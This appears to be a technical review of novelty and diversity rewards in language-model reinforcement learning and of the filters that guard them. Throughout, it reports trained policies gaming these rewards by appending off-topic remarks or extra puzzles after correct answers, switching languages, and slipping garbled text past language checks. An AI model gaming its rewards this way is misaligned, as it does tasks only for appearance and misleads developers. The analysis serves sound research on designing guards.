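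Designers can therefore lower the maximum bonus, improve the quality reward or raise β. Raising β also increases the penalty on every other change to the policy. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) tested a stronger penalty by itself on a model trained to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a program can check. With ordinary GRPO, the trained model did better than the original when it had up to about 16 attempts at a theorem, but worse when it had hundreds. Raising β from 0.02 to 0.10 stopped this deterioration but brought no substantial gain over the original model.

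### Paying for rank

To add variety and not only preserve it, He and colleagues introduced an unlikeliness reward. It addresses a bias they found in GRPO, which often made common correct proofs more probable but rarely the least common ones. Those rare proofs matter when a model has many attempts. A model that finds a proof once in 512 attempts on average has a 63% chance of finding it at least once in 512 attempts. Making the proof 20% more probable raises that chance to 70%, although the success rate of a single attempt hardly changes.

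The method samples 32 proofs of a theorem and ranks them by their probability under the current policy. A failed proof earns nothing. A correct proof earns from about 0.75 if it is the most probable to nearly 1 if it is the least probable. Because only rank matters, the least probable proof earns the same whether it is ten times or a billion times less probable than the next one, so the model gains nothing by making it even less probable. Lean ignores comments, so a model could in principle make a valid proof less probable by adding a strange comment, but this would raise its reward by at most about 0.25.

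In one pass through 9,600 training theorems, with 32 attempts at each, the untrained model solved 7,707. Ordinary GRPO solved 7,860, and the version with the unlikeliness reward and a higher β solved 8,023. Taking two optimisation steps on each batch instead of one raised this to 8,065. But two steps and the higher β without the unlikeliness reward gave 8,008, so most of the improvement did not depend on that reward. On held-out theorems, the unlikeliness reward clearly improved the model's success with many attempts but slightly reduced it with one or two.

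Sun and colleagues also use rank, but they rank tokens and exclude the top of the ranking rather than the bottom. Their novelty reward for a token is a small network's error in predicting how the reference model will represent the text after that token is added. In their experiments, a token earns this reward only if it was not the policy's most probable choice. A sensible second choice with a probability of 0.3 is therefore eligible, but so is a token with a probability of one in a billion. A guard against noise would need the opposite rule, rewarding only tokens to which the model assigns a reasonably high probability.

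The missing lower limit did no visible damage in the paper's experiments. The reward model's average score for summaries was no lower with the novelty reward, both for Gemma-2B and for the three other models trained. However, the policy was trained against that same reward model, so the scores would not reveal a fault that the reward model overlooks. The KL penalty and the reward model may have limited very unlikely tokens, but the paper does not test training without them.

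### Capping the bonus in CDE

*CDE* limits its bonus for perplexity under the policy to a fraction of the task reward. A response earns

R + ω × min(|R|/κ, α × average surprisal)

Here α scales the surprisal, κ sets the cap and ω is an overall weight that falls during training. With κ = 4 and ω = 1, for example, a correct answer worth 1 point can earn at most 1.25, and a wrong answer worth −1 can rise to at most −0.75. A wrong answer's reward therefore stays negative, however improbable its text. An improbable wrong answer still scores better than a confident wrong one, which is a deliberate part of the paper's design to discourage confident mistakes.

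The cap limits the reward for improbable text without limiting how improbable the text may be. Rare tokens add no reward once a response reaches the cap, but below it, a correct answer with some odd tokens earns more than the same answer without them.

Experiments with Qwen3-4B-Base suggest that this cap is not enough. The average score on four sets of mathematics problems was 48.2 both with ordinary GRPO and with the capped bonus at a constant weight. When the weight fell gradually, the average rose to 48.7 or 49.7, depending on the schedule. The best result, 50.6, came from keeping the weight high early in training and then removing the bonus abruptly. With a constant weight, the policy's entropy kept fluctuating. The bonus seems to have helped the policy find solutions early on and hindered it afterwards.

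### A bonus from a frozen reference model

A bonus based on the current policy's probabilities changes during training, because whatever the policy learns to write stops being novel. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, therefore measure surprisal under the frozen reference model. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model only on logic puzzles and tested it on difficult mathematics problems.

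Their responses run to about 25,000 tokens, most of which are routine. The average surprisal over a whole response hardly varies between responses to the same puzzle, with a standard deviation of only 0.024 nats. The method therefore averages the 100 largest token surprisals in each response, which raises the standard deviation to about 0.25 nats. If s is this average, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of s among the correct responses to the same puzzle, the bonus is

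0.1 × clip((s − μ)/σ, −2, 2)

The clip function replaces values below −2 with −2 and values above 2 with 2. The bonus therefore lies between −0.2 and 0.2, while solving a puzzle is worth about 1. Incorrect responses receive no bonus.

Averaging only the most surprising tokens lets a few rare ones strongly affect the score. Suppose a puzzle has eight correct responses. Seven have scores around 5.0 nats with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the eighth would also score 5.0 without its five meaningless tokens, each with a surprisal of 25 nats. These tokens displace five others of about 5 nats from the top 100 and raise the score by 5 × 20/100 = 1 nat, which puts the eighth response four standard deviations above the mean of the other seven. Without clipping, it would earn a bonus of 0.4, and a hundred such tokens would earn 8, far more than solving the puzzle earns. Clipping limits the bonus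 to 0.2 in both cases.

In practice, μ and σ also include the eighth response, which increases the standard deviation. Five meaningless tokens put that response just over 2 standard deviations above the mean, and even a hundred would not take it beyond about 2.6. So with only eight responses, standardisation limits the bonus more than the clip does. These limits keep the incentive small but don't remove it, because the response with the meaningless tokens still receives the full bonus of 0.2, while the bonuses for the other seven average slightly less than zero. Capping each token's surprisal before averaging would weaken the incentive further. With a cap of 10 nats, the five tokens would raise the score by 0.25 nats instead of 1.

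The KL penalty probably does little to limit how improbable the text becomes. One extra nat on a single top-100 token raises s by 0.01, which is 0.04 standard deviations or 0.004 in reward. The KL coefficient is 0.001, so even if the penalty is summed over all tokens, the bonus for that nat is about four times the penalty until the response reaches the clip. This comparison is rough because the training algorithm rescales rewards, but it suggests that the correctness requirement and the limit on the bonus are the main constraints.

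On OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 competition problems, the model solved 23 problems at least once in 32 attempts before reinforcement learning, 29 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 36 after reinforcement learning with the bonus. With a single attempt, the success rate rose only from 2.8% to 3.2%. Both trained versions solved 20 of the same problems. Only the bonus version solved another 16, and only the ordinary version solved another 9. If the bonus had no effect, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about 23% of the time, so the gain is uncertain.

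The model's reasoning offers some evidence that the bonus rewarded more than odd tokens. Maniparambil and colleagues trained a classifier to label passages by their function. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the number of passages that proposed a tentative idea from 2.0 to 0.6 per response, and the number that abandoned an approach from 0.41 to 0.08. With the bonus, the figures were 1.2 and 0.41. Changing course is improbable under the frozen model but useful on a hard problem. However, the bonus lowered accuracy on some of the puzzles used for training. Accuracy on a bridge-building puzzle was 79.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning but 46.0% with the bonus, measured at the checkpoint with the best mathematics results. Accuracy on two of the other three puzzle types was higher with the bonus.

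### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus rewards a policy for spreading its probability more evenly across tokens. *CDE* points out that, unlike surprisal, the entropy at a given step does not depend on which token the policy draws, so the bonus does not single out unusual choices that turned out well or confident ones that turned out badly.

If an entropy bonus with weight λ replaces the novelty reward in the objective, the best policy becomes

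π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(β + λ)) × exp(R(y)/(β + λ))

The exponent on the reference model's probability is never negative, so an entropy bonus can never make the policy prefer an unlikely response to a more likely one of equal quality. The bonus does flatten the distribution, and it weakens the influence of quality because R is now divided by β + λ. This is still enough for meaningless responses to dominate, because there are so many of them. In the houseplant example with β = 0.1, random strings dominate when λ exceeds about 0.55β. Without a KL penalty, the reference model has no influence on the policy.

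In a small experiment from Bhateja's *Information Dense Question Answering for RLHF*, a student project at Stanford, an entropy bonus reduced repeated three-word sequences by 35% compared with ordinary training. Similarity to human answers also fell, from 0.287 to 0.175 on MAUVE, which runs from 0 to 1. The bonus may have acted partly through length, because the answers were only about half as long and a simple length penalty reduced similarity even further, to 0.117. The sample answers remained well formed.

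Maniparambil and colleagues tried two kinds of entropy bonus in smaller pilot runs before choosing their own method. With the first, added directly to the training objective, the model solved 28% of the OlymMATH-Hard problems in 32 attempts, the same as with their novelty bonus in a pilot of that size. It reached this result after five training steps and then deteriorated, while training with the novelty bonus remained stable for 20 steps. The second adds entropy to the advantage, the number that determines how strongly training reinforces each token. The model then solved 17% of the problems without a KL penalty and 14% with one. Both figures are far below the 29% from ordinary reinforcement learning, but that run was much larger, so the comparison is unfair. They are also below the 23% the model solved before any reinforcement learning, which is harder to explain by run size.

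### The same bonus on two different tasks

*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* compares versions of the unlikeliness reward and an entropy bonus on Dolly, a collection of general instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows the share of distinct words and 4-grams across ten responses, and the quality of the best of the ten. A reward model scores quality on Dolly. The last row for each task is the paper's own method, which rewards responses whose embeddings spread in many directions.

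| Task | Training | Distinct words | Distinct 4-grams | Best of ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dolly | Quality reward only | 0.24 | 0.64 | 8.39 |
| Dolly | With unlikeliness reward | 0.26 | 0.70 | 8.50 |
| Dolly | With entropy bonus | 0.36 | 0.75 | 7.70 |
| Dolly | With embedding spread | 0.28 | 0.69 | 8.74 |
| GSM8K | Quality reward only | 0.09 | 0.32 | 87.9 |
| GSM8K | With unlikeliness reward | 0.26 | 0.86 | 80.4 |
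| GSM8K | With entropy bonus | 0.10 | 0.38 | 92.6 |
| GSM8K | With embedding spread | 0.10 | 0.42 | 91.2 |

On Dolly, the entropy bonus produced the most varied wording and the worst answers. The average quality of a single response fell from 5.65 to 4.71, and even the best of ten responses was worse than with the quality reward alone. The unlikeliness reward added a little variety and slightly improved quality, to 5.86. On GSM8K, by contrast, the entropy bonus raised the best-of-ten result from 87.9 to 92.6, and the unlikeliness reward lowered it to 80.4 while nearly tripling the share of distinct 4-grams.

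If ten answers to a mathematics problem contain far more distinct phrases but are less likely to include a good solution, much of the added variety is probably useless. The quality reward may explain this. He and colleagues had a checker that gave every failed proof zero, so an improbable failure earned nothing. The GSM8K runs used a reward model, which can give a wrong answer a fairly high score, and the unlikeliness reward then favours improbable wrong answers as well as improbable right ones. The paper does not test this explanation. It also used small models, of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The weights of the two rival methods came from their original papers, so better tuning might change the ranking.

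These bonuses rank differently on different tasks, so it is hard to recommend one in general. The change in ranking also shows why a measure of distinct n-grams is not evidence that a guard has worked, since the unlikeliness reward got its highest score on that measure where its quality was worst.

### A ceiling or a band

Another option is to limit the perplexity of the text. A ceiling would reject any response whose perplexity is above a set value, or withhold its novelty reward. A band would add a lower limit to exclude stock phrases. The argument for a band is that typical outcomes are rarely the most probable ones.

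A biased coin that lands heads 90% of the time shows why. The single most probable result of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, with a surprisal of 152 bits, but it almost never happens. A typical sequence has about 100 tails and a surprisal of about 469 bits, and nearly all sequences fall between 380 and 560 bits. A sequence with 500 tails, as a fair coin would typically produce, has a surprisal of about 1,737 bits. If a language model predicts human writing well, human writing should likewise have a surprisal near the model's average for that kind of writing, well above the most predictable text and well below random tokens. A developer could set the limits by measuring the range of surprisal in human answers to similar prompts.

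A band on the average improbability per token would be easy to get around. Sixteen almost perfectly predictable tokens plus four random ones, each with a probability of one in 100,000, add up to the same 46 nats as the useful houseplant answer. A workable limit would have to apply to single tokens or short passages as well, and to differ between tasks, because a poem is normally less predictable than a worked arithmetic problem. It would still not catch fluent text on the wrong subject, because the perplexity of such text is ordinary.

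Aiming for the right amount of surprise does not guarantee good text either. Lange (2026), in *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*, trained a model to write captions for *New Yorker* cartoons and funny edits to news headlines. The reward combined a model of human ratings with a score that balanced surprise against relevance. After reinforcement learning, each version was either statistically indistinguishable from the fine-tuned model it started from or had collapsed into degenerate text. In a study with 920 rankings, participants strongly preferred captions written by people and did not rate the reinforcement-trained model above its starting point. Lange's explanation is that both parts of the reward detect incongruity, which a random caption also has, but not whether the joke resolves it by making sense in an unexpected way.

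### Does a ceiling forbid originality?

All these limits can also suppress original work, because it is improbable too. An idea that the reference model would produce once in a million attempts has the same surprisal as gibberish that it would produce equally rarely. A KL penalty lowers the reward for both by the same amount, and a perplexity ceiling rejects both. A strict limit could, for example, exclude the rare proofs that He and colleagues wanted to reinforce.

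The objection is strongest against a ceiling on how improbable the text may be. A cap on the bonus still allows improbable text but gives no extra reward for it. The policy can still adopt an idea with a reference probability of one in a million if the idea is good enough. With β = 0.1, the idea needs a quality lead of 1.38 points over ordinary answers to become equally probable, and with β = 0.02 it needs only 0.28. Lowering β therefore makes it easier for the policy to adopt original ideas, but also gibberish that wrongly receives a high quality reward.

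A ceiling on how improbable text may be need not exclude most original ideas, because an unusual idea does not require unusual wording throughout. A proof may depend on one surprising substitution, with a surprisal of perhaps 14 nats, and continue with routine algebra. Over 500 tokens, that substitution raises the average surprisal by less than 0.03 nats per token. Random text is improbable at almost every token, so a ceiling on the average over a long passage can distinguish it from the proof fairly well. A strict limit on single tokens would block the substitution, but it would also catch a few random words hidden in an otherwise predictable answer, which a ceiling on the average could miss. A developer who tightens the single-token limit to catch such words therefore also excludes some original ideas.

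Some original writing would still fail any such test, because new notation, invented words and experimental poetry can be improbable from beginning to end. Telling them apart from noise requires judging what the text achieves, which the reference model's probabilities do not measure.

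## Incoherent text and language switching, and filters for coherence

Limits on improbability don't exclude all useless text. If a policy answers an English question in French, the first few words are improbable, but a model that knows French predicts the rest about as well as it would predict English. The switch still earns a high reward for new wording, because French and English sentences share almost no n-grams. Developers who reward new wording therefore often add a filter that examines the text itself, such as a classifier that detects gibberish or identifies the language.

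### A 4-gram reward in mathematics training

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* tested an n-gram reward as a rival to the paper's own method, DARLING. The policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote eight solutions to each mathematics problem. The novelty score of a solution was

(number of distinct 4-grams found only in this solution) / (total number of 4-grams in this solution)

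A solution scores 0 if all its 4-grams also occur in the other seven solutions, and 1 if none of them do and it never repeats itself. Correct solutions received this score as their reward, and wrong ones received no reward.

A policy can raise this reward without improving the mathematics. If a correct solution contains 400 4-grams, 160 of them unique to it, the reward is 0.4. If the policy adds a passage with another 400 4-grams, 380 of them unique, the reward rises to 540/800, or 0.675. The added text has to keep changing, since repeating one odd sentence would not work when the numerator counts each distinct 4-gram only once.

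The policy learned to exploit the reward, often by writing in a different language or reflecting on how difficult the problem was. An appendix to the paper gives an example from a three-dimensional geometry problem. After the final answer, 8, the model keeps writing under several new headings. The added text includes a remark that its choice of coordinates was "fuzzy", a claim of more confidence in turning three-dimensional geometry problems into equations, speculation about similar problems in four dimensions, and a difficulty rating for the AMC 8, an American school competition. All of this is readable English about the problem, but none of it helps to solve it. It raises the novelty reward because other solutions are unlikely to contain the same remarks, whereas many of them share standard steps and equations.

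The table shows average success rates, in percent, on four sets of competition problems.

| Training reward | One attempt (pass@1) | At least one success in 128 attempts (pass@128) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 14.32 | 50.17 |
| Correctness only | 23.40 | 53.42 |
| Correctness and 4-gram novelty | 22.49 | 54.46 |
| Correctness and novelty of meaning (DARLING) | 26.91 | 61.04 |

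The 4-gram reward lowered pass@1 by 0.9 points. This is weak evidence that the reward harms accuracy, because pass@1 rose slightly on one of the four sets and three of the sets have 30 problems each. The solutions themselves are better evidence of exploitation. Accuracy probably fell so little because wrong solutions received no reward, so the policy had to solve the problem before extra text could increase its reward.

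The same reward caused no reported trouble when the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on general requests. With the other training settings equal, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which GPT-4o compares answers, was 53.8% with the 4-gram reward and 52.6% without it. On NoveltyBench, the number of distinct answers per prompt rose from 2.28 to 3.59. In these runs a reward model scored the whole response, so useless additions could lower the quality score, whereas the mathematics runs checked only the final answer. The mathematics runs also had no KL penalty, but the penalty in the general runs was small (β = 0.001), so the reward model more likely explains the difference. The paper does not test the two separately.

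### Comparing meaning instead of wording

DARLING replaces the count of 4-grams with a classifier that compares meanings. It computes the novelty score in four steps:

1. The policy writes eight responses to a prompt.
2. The classifier labels each of the 28 possible pairs as the same or different in meaning.
3. A program groups responses with the same meaning into clusters.
4. Each response scores the share of the other responses that differ from it.

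The paper illustrates this with four jokes about programming, two of which rely on the double meaning of "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the three other jokes, so it scores 2/3. The remaining two each differ from all three others, so they score 1.

For open-ended requests, the researchers trained the classifier on human judgements about responses to 1,000 prompts. On held-out prompts, it agreed with people 78% of the time, more often than GPT-4o or o1-mini did. For mathematics, a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, labelled whether two solutions used different strategies. A classifier trained on those labels matched Llama's labels on 89% of held-out examples, though people might judge some of the pairs differently than Llama did.

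A good classifier of this kind removes the reward for rewording, because a paraphrase stays in the same cluster. Remarks after the final answer should earn nothing either, since they do not change the strategy, and neither should a translated solution if the classifier can interpret the language. The score also has a low ceiling, because a response that already differs from all seven others gains nothing by becoming stranger.

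However, the classifier would probably label gibberish as different. It checks only whether two texts mean the same thing, so neither text has to be coherent. A random string does not mean the same thing as a useful answer about houseplants, so "different" is the correct label. One random string among seven useful answers would therefore get the full novelty score.

The label for two random strings is harder to predict, because the classifier learned from ordinary model responses. If the classifier groups random strings together, their advantage shrinks as they become more common, as with clustered embeddings. If it treats them all as different, eight random strings would each score 1.

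DARLING relies on its quality reward to exclude such responses, since a random string contains no correct answer. Nonsense inside a correct solution is harder to catch. The labelling instructions for mathematics count two solutions as different even if they share an approach but differ in crucial intermediate steps, and a classifier might mistake a meaningless detour for a new step. The paper reports no such case. The gain in accuracy suggests that the policy did not come to depend on nonsense, but does not rule out occasional use.

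A language model could judge coherence directly. The paper avoided language-model judges for diversity because they take too much computing time during training, but a coherence check would take less. The model would read each of the eight responses to a prompt once, instead of making 28 pairwise comparisons.

### Gibberish detectors

A small classifier can do the same job more cheaply. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, trained a policy to write varied test inputs that would expose faults in another model. For the part of the work in which inputs had to look like natural instructions, they added a gibberish penalty:

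G(x) = −P(x is gibberish)

Here x is the policy's output, and P is the probability a detector assigns. The full reward adds G to the main red-teaming reward, a KL penalty, an entropy bonus and two novelty rewards. One novelty reward falls as x shares more n-grams with the policy's earlier outputs, and the other falls as the embedding of x gets closer to the embeddings of those outputs.

The penalty subtracts at most 1 point, and each novelty reward has a weight of 1. Gibberish therefore lowers the total reward if it raises the two novelty rewards by less than 1 point combined and doesn't raise any other reward. The KL penalty adds little protection because its weight is only 0.001. In the houseplant example, random strings had an entropy of 216 nats and a surprisal of 300 nats under the reference model. A policy that wrote such strings would have a divergence of 84 nats and lose 0.08 points.

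The entropy bonus instead favors random text. Its weight is 0.01, so if it is summed over all tokens, as the formula is written, random strings would earn 2.16 points, compared with 0.46 for a policy with an entropy of 46 nats. The difference of 1.7 points is larger than the maximum gibberish penalty. Random text would probably also lose most of the main reward, and that loss may be what makes its total reward lower.

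Hong and colleagues report that the gibberish penalty was easy to satisfy and stayed small for all the methods they trained, including those without novelty rewards. They give the result as G ≤ −0.1, which literally means a gibberish probability of at least 10%, but they explain it as meaning that most of the text was not gibberish. The paper does not compare training with and without the penalty, so it is unclear how much gibberish the novelty rewards would have produced without it.

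The detector was *autonlp-Gibberish-Detector-492513457* by madhurjindal, a small public classifier for English. It sorts text into four classes:

- **Noise** consists of strings that are not words, such as "fdfer fgerfow2e0d".
- **Word salad** consists of real words that form no sentence, such as "22 madhur old punjab pickle chennai".
- **Mild gibberish** resembles a sentence but has grammatical errors, as in "Madhur study in a teacher".
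- **Clean** text forms a complete and meaningful sentence, such as "I love this website".

A copy of the classifier's documentation on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models, reports 97.4% accuracy on validation data. The documentation suggests that users choose which classes to reject. A lenient filter would reject only noise and word salad, while a strict one would also reject mild gibberish.

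A detector with high validation accuracy can still fail during training, because nobody wrote the validation texts to fool it. A policy rewarded for unusual text will, in effect, search for kinds the detector misses. In a later study, a policy overused punctuation marks to increase its diversity. The same detector missed this, so the researchers added a hand-written rule against it. Such a rule is reliable and easy to apply, but researchers can write it only after they notice the problem.

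Filters that mainly detect broken grammar may well also miss the grammatical nonsense that scored highest on embedding distance in Zhang and colleagues' test. Such filters therefore suit n-gram rewards better than embedding rewards.

### Checks on the language of a response

Language switching also occurs without a novelty reward. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from Mistral AI, found that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code often led to responses that mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. A developer who sees mixed languages in a policy trained with a novelty reward therefore cannot assume that the reward caused them. A comparison run without the reward would help to determine whether it did.

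*Forty Shades of Blue* links language switching more clearly to the diversity reward. Its method, MoDA, penalises responses for being in the wrong language, excessive length and faulty formatting. The paper reports that without the language penalty, quality fell in some cases because the policy mixed languages to exploit the reward. One likely reason is that MoDA measures diversity with an embedding model designed for English, which may place a translation far from the original. A multilingual embedding model should place the two close together, so switching languages should earn little reward.

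Developers have built language checks of very different strictness:

- *Magistral* uses a classifier to identify the language of the problem, the reasoning and the answer, and adds 0.1 to the reward if all three match.
- *Think Natively* (2025) subtracts 1 unless the detector finds exactly one language, that of the question, in both the reasoning and the answer.
- *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) uses a rule based on the ranges of character codes that belong to each script. This is fast and can separate Thai from English, but character ranges alone cannot separate English from most other languages in the Latin alphabet.
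- *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) applies a penalty if the prompt is entirely in English and the response contains any non-English tokens. The response then receives the lowest score in the batch minus 10.

*Nemotron-Cascade* added this penalty even though its quality scores came from a 72-billion-parameter reward model, which the paper describes as providing high-quality signals. Its developers evidently did not rely on that model alone to discourage language mixing.

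A penalty this large can weaken the training signal about quality among the other responses in the group. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight responses have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the eighth contains a foreign word and receives −10. The outlier raises the standard deviation to about 3.5, so the best and worst of the seven differ by only 0.3 after scaling, roughly a tenth of the 3 they would differ by without it. A smaller fixed penalty, or removing the penalized response from the group, would avoid this.

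Policies can also exploit the language check. Wang, Liu and colleagues (*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, 2026) trained models to reason in the language of the question. They found that a check on the whole response could accept garbled text if it contained enough of the target language to pass. Their example mixes Thai with English, Chinese characters and broken code for formulas.

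Their remedy removes the mathematics from a response, identifies the language of each remaining line and computes the share of lines in the target language. A correct response earns 1 point, plus 0.1 if this share reaches a threshold, which rises from 10% to 95% during training. Responses with repetition or faulty formatting earn nothing. Checking lines separately makes it harder to hide foreign or garbled passages in a long response, but it does not show that a line makes sense, since the detector only identifies the language the line most resembles.

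### The cost of enforcing one language

Mixed-language text can be useful. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) found that forcing a model to reason in a single language reduced its performance. Under this constraint, a version trained on German problems kept to the required language up to 99.9% of the time but solved fewer problems. The paper suggests that switching gives a model access to reasoning skills that are stronger in another language. For a model that benefits in this way, a language filter removes some useful switching along with the switching that exploits the novelty reward.

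*Magistral* reports a more favourable result, with little language mixing and no loss on reasoning tasks. But when Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with a similar 0.1 language bonus for whole responses, accuracy on a set of difficult mathematics problems, averaged over French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai, was 31.8%, compared with 40.0% with a reward for correctness alone. Their own method, which uses the line-by-line check, reached 38.3%. It also starts with fine-tuning on mixed-language solutions and gradually raises its requirements, so the check may explain only part of the gain over the whole-response bonus.

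These experiments concern the language of the reasoning, which a user may never read. A developer who mainly wants a readable answer could apply the check only to the answer. The policy could still earn a novelty reward for switching languages in its reasoning, unless the novelty score also covers only the answer. For models that reason before answering, MoDA limits the score in this way by removing the reasoning before it computes the embedding.

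### Poetry, dialect and code

Filters also reject good text. E. E. Cummings's line "anyone lived in a pretty how town" looks like word salad to a reader who expects ordinary syntax. "She study" is the regular form in several English dialects, but it resembles the documentation's example of mild gibberish. An overall accuracy of 97.4% can hide much higher error rates on such text if the validation data contain little of it. During training, these errors would push the policy towards standard prose and reduce the variety that the novelty reward is meant to increase.

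Code and formulas cause a different problem because they belong to no natural language, so a language classifier's labels for them are unreliable. *Magistral* removes both before it runs its check. Wang and colleagues remove mathematical content and leave lines that contain only mathematics out of the calculation. This prevents many false alarms, but a policy could put foreign or random text inside a code block, where the language check would miss it. Running the code or checking its syntax would catch some of this text, but not nonsense in comments.

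As described, the rule in *Nemotron-Cascade* would also penalise a correct answer to an English question about how to write "thank you" in Japanese. A developer could exempt prompts that ask for another language, or allow a small share of foreign words. To set that share, the developer could run the filter on good human answers of each kind, including poems, dialect writing and code, and measure how many it rejects.

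Even a filter that made no such mistakes would accept fluent padding. In the MoDA experiments, GLM-4-9B learned during training to begin its answers with needless phrases such as "As a model...", which the reward model did not penalise. Removing these openings raised the quality score on NoveltyBench from 2.74 to 3.30. The phrases were grammatical and in the right language, as were the remarks after the answer to the geometry problem.

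## Off-topic additions, and checks of relevance

*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* describes a policy that added unrelated mathematics problems after its answers. When the researchers began checking that responses resembled the prompt, the policy learned to add material that also resembled the prompt.

### A determinant as a diversity score

The paper's method, DQO (Diversity Quality Optimization), samples a group of responses to each prompt, usually four, and represents each by an embedding of length 1. It puts the similarities between all the responses into a square matrix L and uses the determinant of L as the diversity score. Two responses with similarity s give a matrix with 1s on the diagonal and s in the other two places, so

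det L = 1 × 1 − s × s = 1 − s²

For two responses, the determinant score is 0.19 when their similarity is 0.9 and 0.99 when it is 0.1. Identical responses score zero. The determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram that the two embeddings span, or a squared volume when there are more responses.

A volume, measured by a determinant, is harder to inflate than an average distance. Suppose four responses consist of two pairs of duplicates, and the pairs have nothing in common. Four of the six distances between responses are then 1, so the average is 0.67, but the duplicates make the determinant zero. The researchers saw this difference when they trained models to recommend a city to visit and drew 100 recommendations from each. The model trained with ordinary GRPO recommended Tokyo 97 times. The model rewarded for average distance recommended New Orleans or Asheville 85 times. The model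 rewarded for the determinant named 11 cities, although it recommended Budapest 45 times.

DQO rewards the logarithm of the determinant, which falls towards minus infinity as responses become alike. To keep training stable, the method adds 1 to every diagonal entry, which turns L into L + I, where I is the identity matrix. Each response then earns its own contribution,

α log [det(L + I) / det(L₋ᵢ + I)]

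where L₋ᵢ is the matrix without response i and α sets the weight of diversity. For two responses and α = 1, this is ln[(4 − s²)/2], or 0.47 at a similarity of 0.9 and 0.69 at a similarity of 0.1.

### A second problem after the answer

The policy learned to add unrelated problems when the researchers combined this term with an outcome reward on GSM8K. In one prompt, Gretchen has 70 gold coins, 30 more than she has silver coins, and the task is to find the total. The policy correctly calculates 40 silver coins and a total of 110. It then adds a problem about which digit appears first in the units place of the sum 5 + 5² + … + 5²⁰⁰⁵, lists four options and starts a solution.

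The outcome reward depends only on the answer to the coin problem, so the addition does not lower it. But the diversity term uses an embedding of the whole response. As a rough approximation, suppose the embedding of a two-part response points midway between the embeddings of its parts. Two plain solutions with a similarity of 0.9 each earn 0.47. If each adds a different problem, unrelated to the coins and to the other addition, their similarity falls to 0.45 and each earns 0.64. If both add the same problem, their similarity rises to 0.95 and each earns 0.44. The reward is therefore highest when different responses add different problems.

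A gain of 0.17 can matter even though it is small beside the reward for a correct answer. When all four responses are correct, as will often happen on easy problems, they receive the same outcome reward, so only the diversity term affects GRPO's comparison within the group. The scaling then magnifies the differences in that term.

The KL penalty probably does little to discourage the policy from adding a new exercise. The policy started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model trained on mathematical text, where exercises often follow one another. The reference model may well assign a high probability to a new exercise as a continuation.

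### Similarity to the prompt

The researchers next multiplied the diversity term by the cosine similarity between the prompt and response embeddings. A response that drifted from the question would then receive a smaller reward for being different.

The policy adapted. In another prompt, Bobby takes a 30-minute lunch and two 15-minute breaks each working day, and the question is how many hours these add up to in five days. The policy correctly answers 5, then adds a puzzle about Bobby's dog, which is on a diet and needs a two-minute walk for every meal. It calculates that seven meals require 14 minutes of walking. The puzzle includes a condition about double meals that the solution ignores, and it repeats the original prompt's instruction to think step by step.

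An example with made-up similarities shows why such a puzzle can increase the reward when an unrelated problem does not. Suppose each solution has a similarity of 0.8 to the prompt. An unrelated problem has a similarity of zero to everything else. A related puzzle has a similarity of 0.6 to the prompt, and 0.5 to each solution and to the other response's puzzle. The embedding of a two-part response again points midway between the embeddings of its parts.

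| Content of both responses | Similarity to each other | Similarity to the prompt | Diversity term | Diversity term × similarity to the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solution only | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Solution and an unrelated problem | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Solution and a related puzzle | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

Adding the unrelated problem makes the responses more varied, but it also makes them less similar to the prompt, which cancels the gain. Its reward is only slightly lower than the plain solution's, because the correct solution keeps the response fairly close to the prompt. Adding the related puzzle increases variety less but keeps the response close to the prompt, so its reward is higher than the plain solution's.

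Embedding similarity reflects what a text is about, and a text can be about Bobby and his minutes without helping to answer the question. The multiplication can also penalise useful originality. For example, an answer about houseplants might explain a watering wick by comparing it to an oil lamp. The comparison helps the reader, but it may move the answer away from the prompt in embedding space.

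A stricter check might also miss the dog puzzle. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026), which trains a model to rewrite training examples, computes diversity only among rewrites that remain consistent with the task. If a rewrite needed only a correct answer to count as consistent, Bobby's response would pass.

### A reward model that reads the whole response

The researchers solved the problem by replacing the outcome reward with a reward model. They report that the additions did not occur with the reward model because it scores the entire response, not just the final answer. They give no rate of off-topic text for either kind of reward, so the evidence is their observation and the two examples. They consider the need for a reward model a limitation, since many reasoning tasks use outcome rewards.

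A reward model protects against useless text only if the penalty for low quality exceeds the gain in diversity. The researchers in effect tested this balance when they varied γ, the weight on the identity matrix that stabilises the determinant. For two responses with similarity s, the determinant is (1 + γ)² − s². At γ = 1, lowering s from 0.9 to 0.1 raises the logarithm of the determinant by 0.22. At γ = 0.1, the same change raises it by 1.10, about five times as much. Reducing γ therefore increases the incentive to be different, even though α stays the same.

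On Dolly, the collection of general instructions, reducing γ from 1 to 0.1 raised the share of distinct words across ten responses from 0.28 to 0.57. The average quality of a single response fell from 6.56 to 3.44, and the best of ten fell from 8.74 to 6.38. The paper shows no responses from this run, so they may have been off-topic, incoherent or just poor. The reward model was in place throughout but did not prevent the drop in quality.

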